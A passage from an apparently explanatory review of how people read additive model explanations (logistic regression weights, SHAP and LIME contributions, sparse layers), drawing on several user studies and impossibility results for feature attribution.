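The apartment model's sum is a price, so a participant who added correctly was finished. In logistic regression, one of the most common models for yes-or-no decisions, the sum is in log odds, and a further step converts it to a probability:

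probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−sum))

Converting between odds and probabilities makes a logistic model's weights harder to use. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) give the example of a feature with a weight of 1.61 in a model that predicts a bad outcome. One more unit of this feature multiplies everyone's odds by five. But it raises Alice's risk from 10% to about 36% and Bob's from 25% to about 63%, so only Bob's passes 50%. Neither of them could work this out from the weight without converting probabilities to odds and back.

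The participants were 36 AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan. Each question showed the weights of two models with two features each, along with an input, both models' outputs and a change to the input. One model was a logistic regression. The other was an approximation that replaces the curved conversion with a straight line, so a weight of 1.61 adds about 0.31 to the probability for both Alice and Bob. Participants did not know what kind of models these were, but had seen three sets of worked examples.

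The professionals could tell from the sign of the weight whether the output would rise or fall, and were only slightly more accurate with the linear version than with the logistic regression (by 3 to 16 percentage points, 95% confidence interval). When they had to say roughly how much the output would change, most answers were right with the linear version. With the logistic regression, the most common answer was "don't know", followed by wrong answers, and accuracy was between 23 and 50 points lower. Both models had the same number of terms, so the difficulty came from converting the sum into a probability, not from adding the terms. A drawback of the linear version is that it turns every risk below about 7% into 0 and every risk above about 93% into 1.

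An auditor who needs only a yes or a no doesn't have to convert the sum to a probability, because the probability is above 50% exactly when the sum is above zero. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked people for yes-or-no answers. They recruited 1,000 people and analysed the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had tried their best. Each participant worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. A decision tree is a flow chart of questions such as "is a greater than 5?", so following it takes no arithmetic. For the other two models, participants filled in a worksheet with a blank for every product and every total. The features were labelled only with letters, so nobody could guess from knowledge of the subject.

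After participants gave their first answer, the researchers changed one input slightly and asked for the new output. Participants could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for new ones. The correct answer was yes half the time, and half of the changes altered it, so someone who guessed would get each question right 50% of the time and both right 25% of the time.

| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
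|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The 64% score for logistic regression is low for a task that needed at most five multiplications and a few additions, all laid out in order. If everyone who couldn't do the task had guessed, only about 27% of participants would have worked out the answer properly, compared with 54% for the tree. The numbers may explain some of the difficulty. On one worksheet, participants had to multiply the weights 0.2, −0.09, −0.26, 0 and −0.21 by inputs such as −218 and −220, and losing a minus sign could reverse the answer.

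Slack and colleagues tested whether the number of operations predicts how well people do. They counted the arithmetic steps and comparisons needed to run the model on a given input. One decision tree, for instance, needed 17 operations for one input and 32 for another. People took longer on models that needed more operations, and some spent over 30 minutes on a neural network. Accuracy fell clearly with the number of operations only for decision trees. Logistic regression models, which had two, three or five features, showed no clear trend.

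So this study does not show that a sum of five terms is harder than a sum of two. The range may have been too narrow, or misunderstandings too common, for such an effect to appear. Slack and colleagues suspect that some participants did not understand the logistic regression and neural network tasks. The neural network results also suggest that slips in arithmetic were not the main problem. One neural network worksheet contained seven weighted sums, four of which used the results of earlier ones, while logistic regression needs only one sum. If slips had been the main problem, the extra sums should have produced many more of them, but accuracy on the original input was not significantly lower for neural networks than for logistic regression.

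Participants could take their time over these sums. Time limits affect which explanations are practical, and *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) tested people under a time limit.

### Thirty-two concepts, with the adding done by machine

An auditor needs to know the value of each feature before she can add up their contributions for a new input. This is easy for the number of bathrooms, but much harder when she has to find the features in a photograph. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues studied this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), using a model that sorts photos into scenes. The explanation for each scene is a weighted sum of concepts that are present or absent. In one example, every photo starts with 3.71 points for "golf course". Grass adds 2.61 and sky adds 1.85, while a building subtracts 1.94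 and a wall subtracts 1.75. People and roads have smaller weights.

A photo with only grass and sky scores 3.71 + 2.61 + 1.85 = 8.17. The explanation's prediction is the scene with the highest score.

The researchers gave 125 people recruited online a photo and a list of concepts, and asked them to tick the concepts they saw. The interface then calculated a score for each of four possible scenes. Three groups had explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and a fourth saw ten example photos of each scene instead of concepts. The researchers chose photos for which the explanation agreed with the model, so ticking every concept correctly always gave the right scene the highest score.

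| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Model's scene had the top score | Median time per photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 72% | 65% | 17 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61% | 63% | 28 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 57% | 64% | 46 seconds |

Participants did not have to add anything in this experiment. The researchers calculated the middle column from the participants' ticks, so it does not depend on which scene they chose. About a third of the predictions were still wrong, only because participants had misjudged what was in the photo. The group with example photos predicted the model's scene nearly as often, 60% of the time, and needed only 12 seconds per photo.

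As the list grew, people overlooked more of the concepts that were present, but their predictions got no worse. One possible reason is that the longer explanations contain many small weights. In the paper's example, a 37-concept explanation of "bedroom", bed has a weight of 4.2 and flower has −0.1, so missing the flower would rarely change which scene scores highest. This would favour leaving the addition to a machine, which does not let small terms dilute large ones.

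Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. They base this limit on the decline in recognition and on participants' preferences. When participants chose among explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 and only 6% chose 64. No participant worked with more than 32 concepts, and accuracy did not fall between 8 and 32. The study therefore shows how many concepts people find tolerable and how much they overlook, but not how many concepts it takes for their predictions to become less accurate.

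### A weight for every word

A bag-of-words text classifier can have thousands of weights, one for each word in its vocabulary. It ignores word order and adds up the contributions of the words that occur in a text. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) trained one to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. It got 88% right, while people manage only about 60%, so participants could not predict the model's output just by judging the reviews themselves.

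The experiment lasted about 90 minutes and had about 25 people in each group. Participants saw 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews. For each, they first guessed whether the model had labelled it genuine or fake. After learning the answer, they had three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence in its label, without changing what it said about the hotel. For example, they could change "my husband and I" to "we", but could not add a claim that the staff were rude. The model's confidence updated as they typed. In one group, the training reviews had highlighting that showed the weight of each word. The test reviews had none, so the researchers could see what people had learned.

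Participants who had seen the weights guessed the model's label correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for those who had not. The difference is well within chance, and neither group did much better than random guessing. These figures cover both training and test reviews, because even in training the highlighting appeared only after the guess. In the editing task, seeing the weights helped participants lower the model's confidence by 21.3 percentage points on average, compared with 8.0 for those without weights. On the test reviews, where the highlighting was gone, the group that had seen the weights still lowered it by 8.9 points, compared with 5.9 for the other group.

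Editing a review to lower its score takes less knowledge than guessing its label. Suppose a participant has learned that "family" contributes 0.5 towards "fake". If she deletes the word, the score falls by about 0.5, whatever other words the review contains. But to guess the label, she needs the total. If the other words add up to −2, the model labels the review genuine despite "family", and if they add up to +2, it labels the review fake with or without the word. Arora and colleagues designed the editing task because they thought people might learn a few associations between words and labels without understanding how the words combine.

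The result fits that view but does not prove it. The 3-point advantage at test is uncertain (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 6.0), and the two groups reversed the model's label about equally often (16% and 15% of the test reviews). Unlike guessers, editors knew the model's label and could try one change after another. Also, someone who remembers the weights of only ten words will guess badly on a review of a hundred words, however well she adds. The experiment shows that people did not know the total, but it does not show whether they failed to combine the weights or had learned too few of them.

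Arora and colleagues then repeated the experiment with BERT, a neural network language model that they had trained on the same task. BERT is not linear, so no fixed list of word weights describes it exactly. They compared several explanations. Two of them, LIME and integrated gradients, described one review at a time. Integrated gradients gives each word a contribution by following how the output changes between a neutral reference input and the actual review. For another explanation, they trained a bag-of-words model to imitate BERT, using BERT's labels for 13,700 further hotel reviews. This model agreed with BERT on 88% of them. One group of participants saw this model's weights as highlighting, and another saw the highlighting plus the 20 words that counted most strongly towards each label.

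| Explanation of BERT seen in training | Correct guesses | Confidence lowered at test (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 |
| Weights of the linear imitation | 60.5% | 14.9 |
| The same weights and a list of 40 words | 55.7% | 23.6 |

The word list more than doubled the effect of people's edits compared with no explanation, and this time the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Participants with the list reversed BERT's label on 32% of the test reviews, compared with 12% for those without an explanation. But their guesses were no more accurate than other participants' guesses. This suggests, more strongly than the result for the original linear model, that people can learn to use single terms but still can't work out the total.

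People learned more about how to change BERT's output from a linear imitation of BERT than from LIME's separate explanations of each review, even though the imitation was wrong about BERT 12% of the time. This shows an advantage of fixed weights. A contribution from LIME holds only near the review it came from, so what a participant learns from one review may be wrong for the next. The imitation gives "family" the same weight in every review, so participants can reuse what they learn about it.

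### Shortening the explanation or shortening the model

If long sums are the problem, one remedy is to show people only the largest terms. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) shows that this works much better if the model itself has few terms. The last layer of an image classifier is a linear model. The earlier layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features (2,048 in this case), and the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each class. In a standard network, every class uses all 2,048 features. Wong et al. replaced this dense layer with a sparse one, in which most of the weights are zero, by refitting it with a penalty on the size of the weights. A standard network's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 classes, fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

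Wong and colleagues tested whether people could predict the network's output from its features and weights. They showed participants five features that the network uses to recognise a class, along with their weights, but participants did not know the class. Each feature appeared as an artificial image that activates it strongly. Participants then picked which of three photos best matched the features, and were right if the network gave that photo the highest probability of the class. They were right in 63.0% of 1,000 tasks with features from the sparse layer, and in 35.6% with features from the dense layer. Guessing would give 33.3%.

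The sparse layer helped even when the right answer was a photo of something else that the network rated highly for the class. In those cases participants got 57% right with the sparse layer and 31% with the dense one, so they were not simply working out what the object was and picking a picture of it.

Both groups saw five features, so this result doesn't prove that people can handle a short sum but not a long one. Five features were a fair sample of the sparse layer, which used 39 per class on average in this experiment, but not of the dense layer, which used 2,048, even though the researchers chose only from features with a substantial weight. Participants with the dense layer may have understood everything they saw and still had too little information. Neither group had to calculate a total, since they could choose a photo by its general resemblance to the five images.

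Wong and colleagues also measured, without human participants, how well a model predicts when it keeps only its largest terms. They used a version of BERT that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, a task where guessing is right 50% of the time. The dense layer was right 91.5% of the time with all its features and 53.1% with the top five. The sparse layer was right 90.4% of the time in both cases. A list of the five largest weights would therefore account for nearly all of the sparse model's accuracy but be almost useless for the dense one, although the two models are about equally accurate and the lists would look alike. An auditor given such a list needs to know how much of the total it leaves out.

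Reading only some of the terms can be enough to find a fault. Wong and colleagues examined a BERT model that other researchers had retrained because an earlier version treated mentions of religion, nationality and other identities as signs of a toxic comment. A sparse last layer let them see that the new version had overcorrected and counted such words as evidence against toxicity. They tested this by adding the word "christianity" to the end of toxic comments. In one case the model's score fell from 0.52 to 0.49, below the threshold of 0.5, so the model no longer classified the comment as toxic. They had correctly predicted from the weights which way the score would move. But that comment was already close to the threshold, and they would have needed the total to predict which comments would cross it.

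## What do readers do with the numbers they are given?

A test score shows how often people predict a model correctly, but not how they reach their answers. Someone who wrongly predicts a loan decision may have added badly, looked only at the debts, or ignored the explanation. In two studies published in 2026, Bin Rawshan and colleagues tried to find out which of these people do. In each study, they had a small group of students think aloud, tested several hundred people online, and then fitted a computer model of the students' methods to the answers. One model, CoAX, covers people who read the contributions to a single prediction, and the other, CoXAM, covers people who read a linear model's weights or a decision tree.

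### Reading bars aloud

In CoAX, 20 undergraduates predicted how an AI system would classify cases with five attributes each. A wine, for instance, had values for alcohol, pH, sulphates, sulphur dioxide and "vinegar taint". The system answered only "Type 1" or "Type 2", so that students could not rely on what they knew about good wine. For each case, they made one prediction from the attribute values alone and another with an explanation, and then saw the right answer.

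One kind of explanation showed signed contributions as coloured bars, red for one type and blue for the other. The researchers left numbers off the bars to avoid overloading people, so people had to "add" the contributions by judging by eye whether there was more red or more blue.

All the students who saw signed bars weighed red against blue, some more thoroughly than others. One chose Label 1 "because Alcohol has a very large red bar". Another counted the bars and found "more blue". Students often looked only at the largest bars, and turned to the smaller ones when the large ones roughly balanced. Bin Rawshan and colleagues call all of this summing, although the shortcuts can give different answers. For the loan with contributions of +3, +2 and −4, a reader who adds or counts would predict approval, but one who looks only at the largest bar would predict refusal. If the contributions were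 +1, +1 and −4, a reader who counts would still predict approval, but one who adds would predict refusal.

Psychologists have found similar shortcuts in other decisions. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions*, describe two that save effort by discarding information. With "take-the-best", people follow the most reliable cue that distinguishes the options, and with "equal weights", they count the favourable cues.

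Students used unsigned importance scores, which left out the direction, in more varied ways. Some remembered the directions and then added up the scores. One had learned that high sulphates pointed to Label 2, but chose Label 1 because the other scores together outweighed the score for sulphates. Others used the scores only to decide which attributes to look at, and then matched the case to earlier ones. A student who saw that alcohol and sulphates were the most important attributes chose Label 2 "because I remember similar values" from a previous example.

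A few students treated the scores as facts about the wine. One decided that a wine was Type 1 whenever vinegar taint was more important than alcohol. This is a mistake because the same score can come from opposite facts. With the loan, a score of 4 for debts could mean that heavy debts supported a refusal or that a lack of debts supported an approval.

Students without an explanation picked one or two attributes that seemed to matter and ignored the rest. Some students with an explanation ended up doing the same. One stopped using the importance scores because predictions based on them were "sometimes wrong anyway".

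### Signed and unsigned bars in a larger test

The online test had 335 participants. Each saw signed bars, unsigned bars or no explanation, and worked on incomes, forest types or wines. In each of two sessions, they practised on ten cases with feedback and then predicted 36 more without it. The explanation was visible for only half of these test cases.

| Explanation in practice | Explanation in test | Incomes | Forests | Wines |
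|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed bars | Signed bars | 86% | 95% | 84% |
| Unsigned bars | Unsigned bars | 80% | 62% | 65% |
| Signed bars | None | 80% | 57% | 67% |
| Unsigned bars | None | 74% | 59% | 69% |
| None | None | 68% | 58% | 61% |

People who could see signed bars during the test predicted significantly better than people without an explanation in all three datasets, and better than people with unsigned bars on forests and wines. But the bars came from the system's prediction for the case in question, a form of leakage that let participants work out the answer by comparing colours, even if they knew nothing else about the system.

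The cases without bars are a better test of what people had learned. On forests, the group that had practised with signed bars fell from 95% to 57% without them, about the same as people who had never seen an explanation. Bin Rawshan and colleagues report a general trend for people who have practised with explanations to predict better without them than people who haven't. However, their pairwise tests support this in only one of six comparisons, the one for unsigned bars on wines.

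A further 165 people, a third of the total, failed a comprehension check and did not take part. To pass, people assigned to signed bars had to pick the two attributes that pushed towards Type 2, while those assigned to unsigned bars had to pick the two most important attributes. Everyone in the signed group had therefore already shown that they could read the direction of a bar. If one check was harder than the other, the groups may also have differed in ability.

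The researchers then used CoAX, a model with a formula for each strategy, to infer how people had reached their answers. They matched each participant in each session to the strategy that best fitted the 18 answers. About 14% fitted guessing best, and the researchers left them out of the strategy figures. Everyone else who could see signed bars fitted summing best. When the bars were hidden, 32% to 65% still summed, depending on the dataset, using contributions they remembered from similar cases. The rest judged by the few attributes they thought mattered.

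With unsigned bars on the screen, the matches were more mixed:

| Strategy with unsigned bars | Share, by dataset |
|---|---|
| Supplying the directions from memory and summing | 37–39% |
| Matching to remembered cases on the most important attributes | 18–37% |
| Ignoring the explanation | 22–35% |
| Treating the scores as attribute values | 3–7% |

In all three datasets, people classified as summing the numbers predicted significantly better than those classified as ignoring the explanation. This comparison is partly circular, because the researchers inferred each person's strategy from the same answers they scored. Summing usually gives the right answer, so someone who is often right for any reason is more likely to be classified as summing.

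### What answers can reveal about a strategy

Everyone with signed bars matched summing, but this shows only that they followed the colours, not that they added up five contributions. Summing is the only strategy in CoAX that uses the direction of the bars, so it will tend to fit anyone who follows the colours at all. The researchers also allowed the summing formula to use between one and four of the five attributes, so it can describe a student who looked at one large red bar as well as one who weighed several bars against each other.

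Atun, de Gardelle and Usher (2026), in *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions*, show how easily such a classification can go wrong. They simulated people choosing between two job candidates rated from 1 to 9 on three to five attributes. Each simulated person picked one attribute at random, with more important attributes more likely to be picked, and chose the candidate with the higher rating on it if the difference was at least three points. Otherwise, they tried another attribute. They never combined ratings across attributes, but a standard procedure for classifying choices as either weighted averaging or take-the-best labelled them as weighted averaging in 85% of cases with three attributes and 74% with five.

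Response times can help show whether people judge by a single attribute or average several. If one candidate is far better on some attributes and far worse on others, someone who looks at a single attribute will see a large difference and decide quickly, while someone who averages will find the candidates close and take longer. When Atun and colleagues tested people, the results favoured fast averaging over single attributes. People may well combine information when they read bars too, but CoAX was fitted only to their answers, which cannot show whether they do.

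Researchers can also leave participants unclassified when two strategies explain their answers equally well. *Most people do not ignore salient invalid cues in memory-based decisions* did this, and counted participants as guessers if even the best strategy implied an error rate of 40% or more.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared CoAX with general-purpose prediction methods that contain no theory of how people reason. CoAX fitted the answers of people shown signed bars most closely. But on a score that penalises a model for each adjustable setting, where lower is better, a small neural network scored 21.3 and CoAX 25.7. The think-aloud sessions are therefore better evidence that people weigh red against blue, though only 20 students took part.

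### Weights compared with rules

Readers who are given weights have to work out the contributions before they can add them. For CoXAM, Bin Rawshan and colleagues trained a small neural network to classify wines or mushrooms from six attributes, and explained it with either a linear model or a decision tree. Both explanations stay the same from case to case. Another 24 students thought aloud while using them.

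Some students estimated the total by roughly multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results. One compared the products to see which were large, and made "a very rough estimate". Another ignored pH and sulphur dioxide because their contributions were small. Rough estimates failed when the total was close to zero, and one student said of such cases that "it is hard to decide".

Other students avoided the multiplication. A bar next to each value showed whether it was high or low compared with other cases, and these students combined the length of the bar with the sign of the weight. For example, if width had a negative weight and a mushroom was very wide, they took that as a reason to predict Type 1. This method ignores the size of the weight, so a reader using it on the loan example would miss that 1,000 of debt changes the score five times as much as 1,000 of income. Feedback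 could partly make up for this. One student noticed after several cases that sulphates mattered "more than I thought".

The researchers had suggested part of this in their tutorial, as a "possible shortcut". Students could focus on attributes that usually make large contributions and see whether their bars were very long or very short. So it is unclear how many students would have thought of ignoring the small terms on their own.

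Students given a decision tree followed its branches. For example, a wine with 13% alcohol was above the first threshold of 11, so the student checked vinegar taint and then sulphates, which led to Type 2. When the tree was hidden, some students remembered the wrong threshold or forgot which attribute came next.

In the larger study, 340 people used explanations in the form of weights, a tree, or a mixture of the two. Each made 40 forward predictions and then 40 counterfactual changes, with the explanation visible in half the cases. For the forward task, the researchers chose cases so that the explanation agreed with the network 90% of the time. Following it perfectly would therefore give a score of 90%, compared with 50% for guessing.

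For mushrooms, people who could see the tree predicted the network's answer 78.7% of the time, compared with 65.6% for those who could see the weights. The researchers give two possible reasons. The mushroom tree was slightly smaller than the wine tree, and the mushroom data had more nonlinear relationships, which a tree can represent better than a sum. Slack and colleagues had found a similar gap between decision trees and logistic regression.

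Hiding the tree lowered accuracy from 78.7% to 63.9% for mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% for wines. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. For wines, people with hidden weights were right 72.3% of the time, clearly more often than people with a hidden tree. Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that weights are easier to internalise. People may instead have made little use of the weights even when they could see them, and learned mainly from the feedback after each case. The study had no group without any explanation, so it cannot separate these possibilities. The mushroom result fits the second one better, since 65.6% is far below the 90% that correct arithmetic would have given.

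The counterfactual task asked for the smallest change that would flip the network's answer. In the think-aloud sessions, one student calculated this change. The total was 290 and the weight for height was 90, so height had to fall by 290/90, or a little over 3, to bring the total to zero. Another student kept moving width, which had "always been a big positive factor", until he thought the answer would flip. Others repeated a change from an earlier case, such as raising the alcohol.

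Participants in the larger study succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with a tree for wines, but there was no significant difference for mushrooms. The explanation may cause some of the failures. The smallest sufficient change puts a case just past the point where the explanation's answer flips, and the network's answer may flip at a different point. When the researchers simulated readers who calculated this change for mushrooms, 69.5% of the changes flipped the explanation's answer but only 48.9% flipped the network's. A reader who calculates perfectly can therefore still fail, and is more likely to succeed by making a larger change than the explanation requires.

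The researchers also used CoXAM to infer which methods people had used. They trained the model by trial and error to choose a method for each case, rewarding correct answers and penalising time. For wines, it mostly used signs and bars, which gave 73.3% correct answers, compared with 48.1% for rough calculation. It favoured rough calculation for mushrooms, where that method was correct 62.7% of the time and signs and bars 52.8%. The researchers attribute this difference to the larger numbers in the wine data, which make mental arithmetic harder. But these figures are for simulated readers, and the model was trained to choose between methods sensibly, so real people may be less adaptable.

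All of these results come from people who passed a comprehension check. Another 300 people, nearly half of those who took it, failed. To pass, participants had to know, for instance, that the weights are the same in every case and that a positive total means Type 2. A professional auditor would probably pass, but a member of the public who receives such an explanation might not.

### When contributions nearly cancel

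The student who struggled with totals near zero had noticed something that CoXAM expresses as a formula. Bin Rawshan and colleagues measure how clear a case is by dividing the size of the total by the sum of the contributions without their signs:

clarity = |sum of contributions| / sum of absolute values

For the loan with contributions of +3, +2 and −4, this ratio is |3 + 2 − 4| / (3 + 2 + 4) = 1/9. If the last contribution were +1 instead of −4, it would be 6/6 = 1. The ratio is 1 when every contribution has the same sign and 0 when they cancel exactly.

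Programmers use the same ratio upside down to identify sums that are difficult even for computers. *Parallel Algorithms for Summing Floating-Point Numbers* (2016) calls it the condition number, which is 9 for the loan. According to a rule stated in *QRecoupling.jl* (2026), if each term is wrong by at most a certain percentage, the total can be wrong by up to that percentage times the condition number. A reader who misjudges each of the three contributions by 10% could therefore get a total that is 90% too low:

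2.7 + 1.8 − 4.4 = 0.1

If a reader misjudges each of the loan's terms (+3, +2 and −4) by 12%, the total can become 2.64 + 1.76 − 4.48 = −0.08, and she predicts a refusal. With terms of +3, +2 and +1, the same errors would still leave a total of at least 5.28. The clarity ratio is the largest percentage error a reader can make in every term without risking the wrong sign. For the loan, it is about 11%, which is a small margin for someone who compares bars by eye or rounds the weights in her head.

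In CoXAM, a simulated reader gathers noisy evidence until there is enough to decide, and the ratio determines how fast the evidence builds up. The chance of getting the sign right is:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × effort × clarity / noise²))

If effort and noise are both 1, the reader is right 88% of the time when all the contributions agree, but only 56% of the time for the loan. The loan decision also takes about 30% longer.

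This relationship is an assumption of the model and was not measured in people, but other research is consistent with it. Forst and Glöckner asked 128 people to choose between two stocks based on the forecasts of four experts, whose past accuracy was shown on the screen. For most participants, the best-fitting model was one in which decisions take longer when it is harder to form a coherent picture from the forecasts. This was true whether people had been told to decide quickly or to take their time.

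The clarity ratio and the dilution effect lead to opposite predictions about long explanations. Adding ten features at +0.1 each would make someone who averages the contributions less confident that the loan will be approved. But it would also raise clarity from 0.11 to 2/10 = 0.20, so CoXAM's reader would find the case easier. Researchers could test this by adding small positive contributions to a mixed list and asking people how sure they are.

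### Three weights or six

In the larger CoXAM study, half of the participants had simple explanations, with three weights or a tree two levels deep, and the other half had six weights or a tree three levels deep. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups. But in the apartment-price experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people predicted much worse from eight weights than from two.

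The most likely reason is that readers in the apartment task had to give an amount in dollars, while those in the CoXAM task only had to say whether the total was above or below zero. Suppose six contributions are +5, −2, +1, −0.5, +0.3 and −0.2, which add up to +3.6. A reader who looks only at the largest gets +5, and one who adds the three largest in size gets +4. Both would be correct in the CoXAM task because their answers have the right sign, but they would be off by 1.4 and 0.4 if they had to state the total.

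People can be quick and accurate when only the sign matters. Atun and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants chose the better of two job candidates from ratings on three, four or five attributes with stated weights. This choice also depends only on a sign, that of the difference between the candidates' totals. Participants were right about 85% of the time and took less than two seconds on average.

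Simulations in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* had suggested that the length of an explanation would matter for forward simulation, because simulated readers who could do only a limited number of calculations did better with fewer terms. But readers who skip the small terms in effect shorten the explanation themselves, and the CoXAM tutorial had encouraged people to skip them.

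Simulations with CoAX gave the opposite result. When Bin Rawshan and colleagues increased the number of attributes from one to nine, accuracy with signed bars rose. This is weak evidence about people, because the model sums by formula, without arithmetic mistakes. The apartment study should count for more because it tested real participants.

The CoXAM study was also not well suited to finding a moderate effect. Its 340 participants were split into 12 groups of about 28, while the first apartment experiment had about 250 per group. A yes-or-no answer also reveals less than a dollar amount, because a reader who estimates a total as +1 instead of +5 still gives the same answer. Six weights may therefore be somewhat harder to use than three even when only the sign matters.

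## What do people wrongly conclude from a correct additive explanation?

A reader can add up every contribution correctly and still draw wrong conclusions about the model by reading too much into them. The contributions explain the model's output in one case, measured from one starting point. They do not show how the output would change if a feature changed, how the model behaves in other cases, or whether what it has learned is true.

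### Two models with the same explanation

Suppose two banks consider only whether an applicant has a steady job and whether she has a guarantor. Each bank outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The AND bank approves people who have both, and the OR bank approves people who have at least one. An applicant with both gets a 1 from each bank. The explanation for each decision compares her with a baseline applicant who has neither and gets a 0 from each bank.

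SHAP's contributions are Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a total among the features. To calculate them here, we start from the baseline applicant and add the job and the guarantor in each order. If we add the job first at the AND bank, the output stays at 0 until the guarantor raises it to 1. At the OR bank, the job raises the output to 1 and the guarantor adds nothing. If we add the guarantor first, the two features swap effects. Each feature's contribution is its average effect over both orders.

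| Order | AND: job adds | AND: guarantor adds | OR: job adds | OR: guarantor adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job, then guarantor | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Guarantor, then job | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both banks therefore have the same explanation, 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. But if the applicant loses her job, the AND bank's output falls to 0 and the OR bank's stays at 1. A reader who subtracts the job's contribution predicts 0.5, which is wrong for both. That prediction would be right for a third bank that gives half a point for each feature, and this bank has the same explanation too.

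A formula shows where the information goes. If v stands for the output when only the named features are present, then:

contribution of job = ½ [v(job) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(guarantor)]

The first bracket is how much a job would help someone without a guarantor. The second is how much the applicant would lose if she lost her job. At the AND bank the first is 0 and the second is 1, and at the OR bank the values are reversed, but the explanation gives only their average. The two brackets are guaranteed to be equal only if the features do not interact.

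A different baseline can give the two banks different explanations, but it doesn't solve the problem. SHAP usually starts from the average prediction. If all four types of applicant are equally common, the explanation is 0.25 + 0.375 + 0.375 for the AND bank and 0.75 + 0.125 + 0.125 for the OR bank. The job contributes 0.375 and 0.125, but losing it would still lower the prediction by 1 at the AND bank and leave it unchanged at the OR bank.

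### What contributions cannot tell about changes

Even without interactions, the sign of a SHAP contribution does not show which way to move a feature. In the earlier loan model, debts had a weight of −0.5 per thousand owed, and the average applicant owed 6,000. Someone who owes 4,000 gets a contribution of −0.5 × (4 − 6) = +1, although more debt would lower her score. Someone who owes exactly 6,000 gets a contribution of 0, although more debt would lower her score just as much. A reader who knows the average can recover the weight in the first case, since 1 / (4 − 6) = −0.5, but the contribution alone is not enough.

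With curved models, knowing the average is not enough either. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the example of a model with one feature:

f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

If x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the average output is 0. A person with x = 1 scores 2, so her one feature contributes +2. She knows that her x is above average and that this raises her score, so she may try to increase it further. But 2 is the highest possible score, and increasing x to 2 would lower her score to 1.

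Kumar and colleagues also consider a model that multiplies its features. If the features are independent and average zero, each gets an equal share of the output, whatever the features' values are. For example, if two features have values of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each contributes 0.5. Raising the first value by 1 increases the output to 1.1, while raising the second by 1 increases it to 11.

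*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result, which applies to any attribution method that is "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline's average output. It is linear if, when a model has no interactions, each feature gets the contribution it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

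Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as one feature increases slightly. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any contribution and any behaviour near the case, some sufficiently flexible model has both. For example, suppose a model with one feature outputs 0 at the baseline, where x = 0, and 2 for the case, where x = 3. The contribution is +2 whether the output climbs steadily all the way or climbs to 3 at x = 2 and then falls back. Increasing x slightly from 3 raises the output in the first model and lowers it in the second.

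Therefore, no rule for reading the contributions is guaranteed to do better than guessing. If a rule correctly labels each rising model at least 80% of the time, it also labels some falling model as rising at least 80% of the time. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough for the theorem to apply.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst-case guarantee is weak evidence about typical models. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used attributions to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple gradients, which describe the model only near the case being explained, sometimes did much better on tables, but no method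 did well on images.

The poor result for direction comes partly from how the researchers read the numbers. They took a larger positive contribution as stronger evidence that raising the feature would help, as they say other researchers do. For a linear model, this reading of SHAP is right for values above the average and wrong for values below it. Integrated gradients did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum instead of its average. This fits the explanation, because no value is below the minimum. The experiments show that this common reading fails, but a better-informed reader might learn more from the same numbers.

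An auditor who can run the model can check more reliably by changing the feature and seeing what happens. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a model is sensitive to a group of ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark. The test would detect a real effect more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm, provided the output cannot change too abruptly.

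### The question that Shapley values do answer

Defenders of the Shapley values can reply that the values are correct answers to a different question, which Kumar and colleagues state as why the model gave this output rather than its average output. For the two banks, that question is why this applicant got a 1 when the baseline applicant got a 0. Her job and her guarantor play identical roles in each bank's rule, so any method that divides the whole difference among the features and treats interchangeable features alike must give each of them 0.5. The total is also the correct answer to one what-if question, because losing both features would lower the output by exactly 1 at either bank.

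Kumar and colleagues doubt that many people want an answer to this question. The average output may not correspond to any real case. For example, the AND bank's average output is 0.25, but no applicant gets 0.25. People who want to change a decision also need to know what particular changes would do, whereas a Shapley value averages over many changes.

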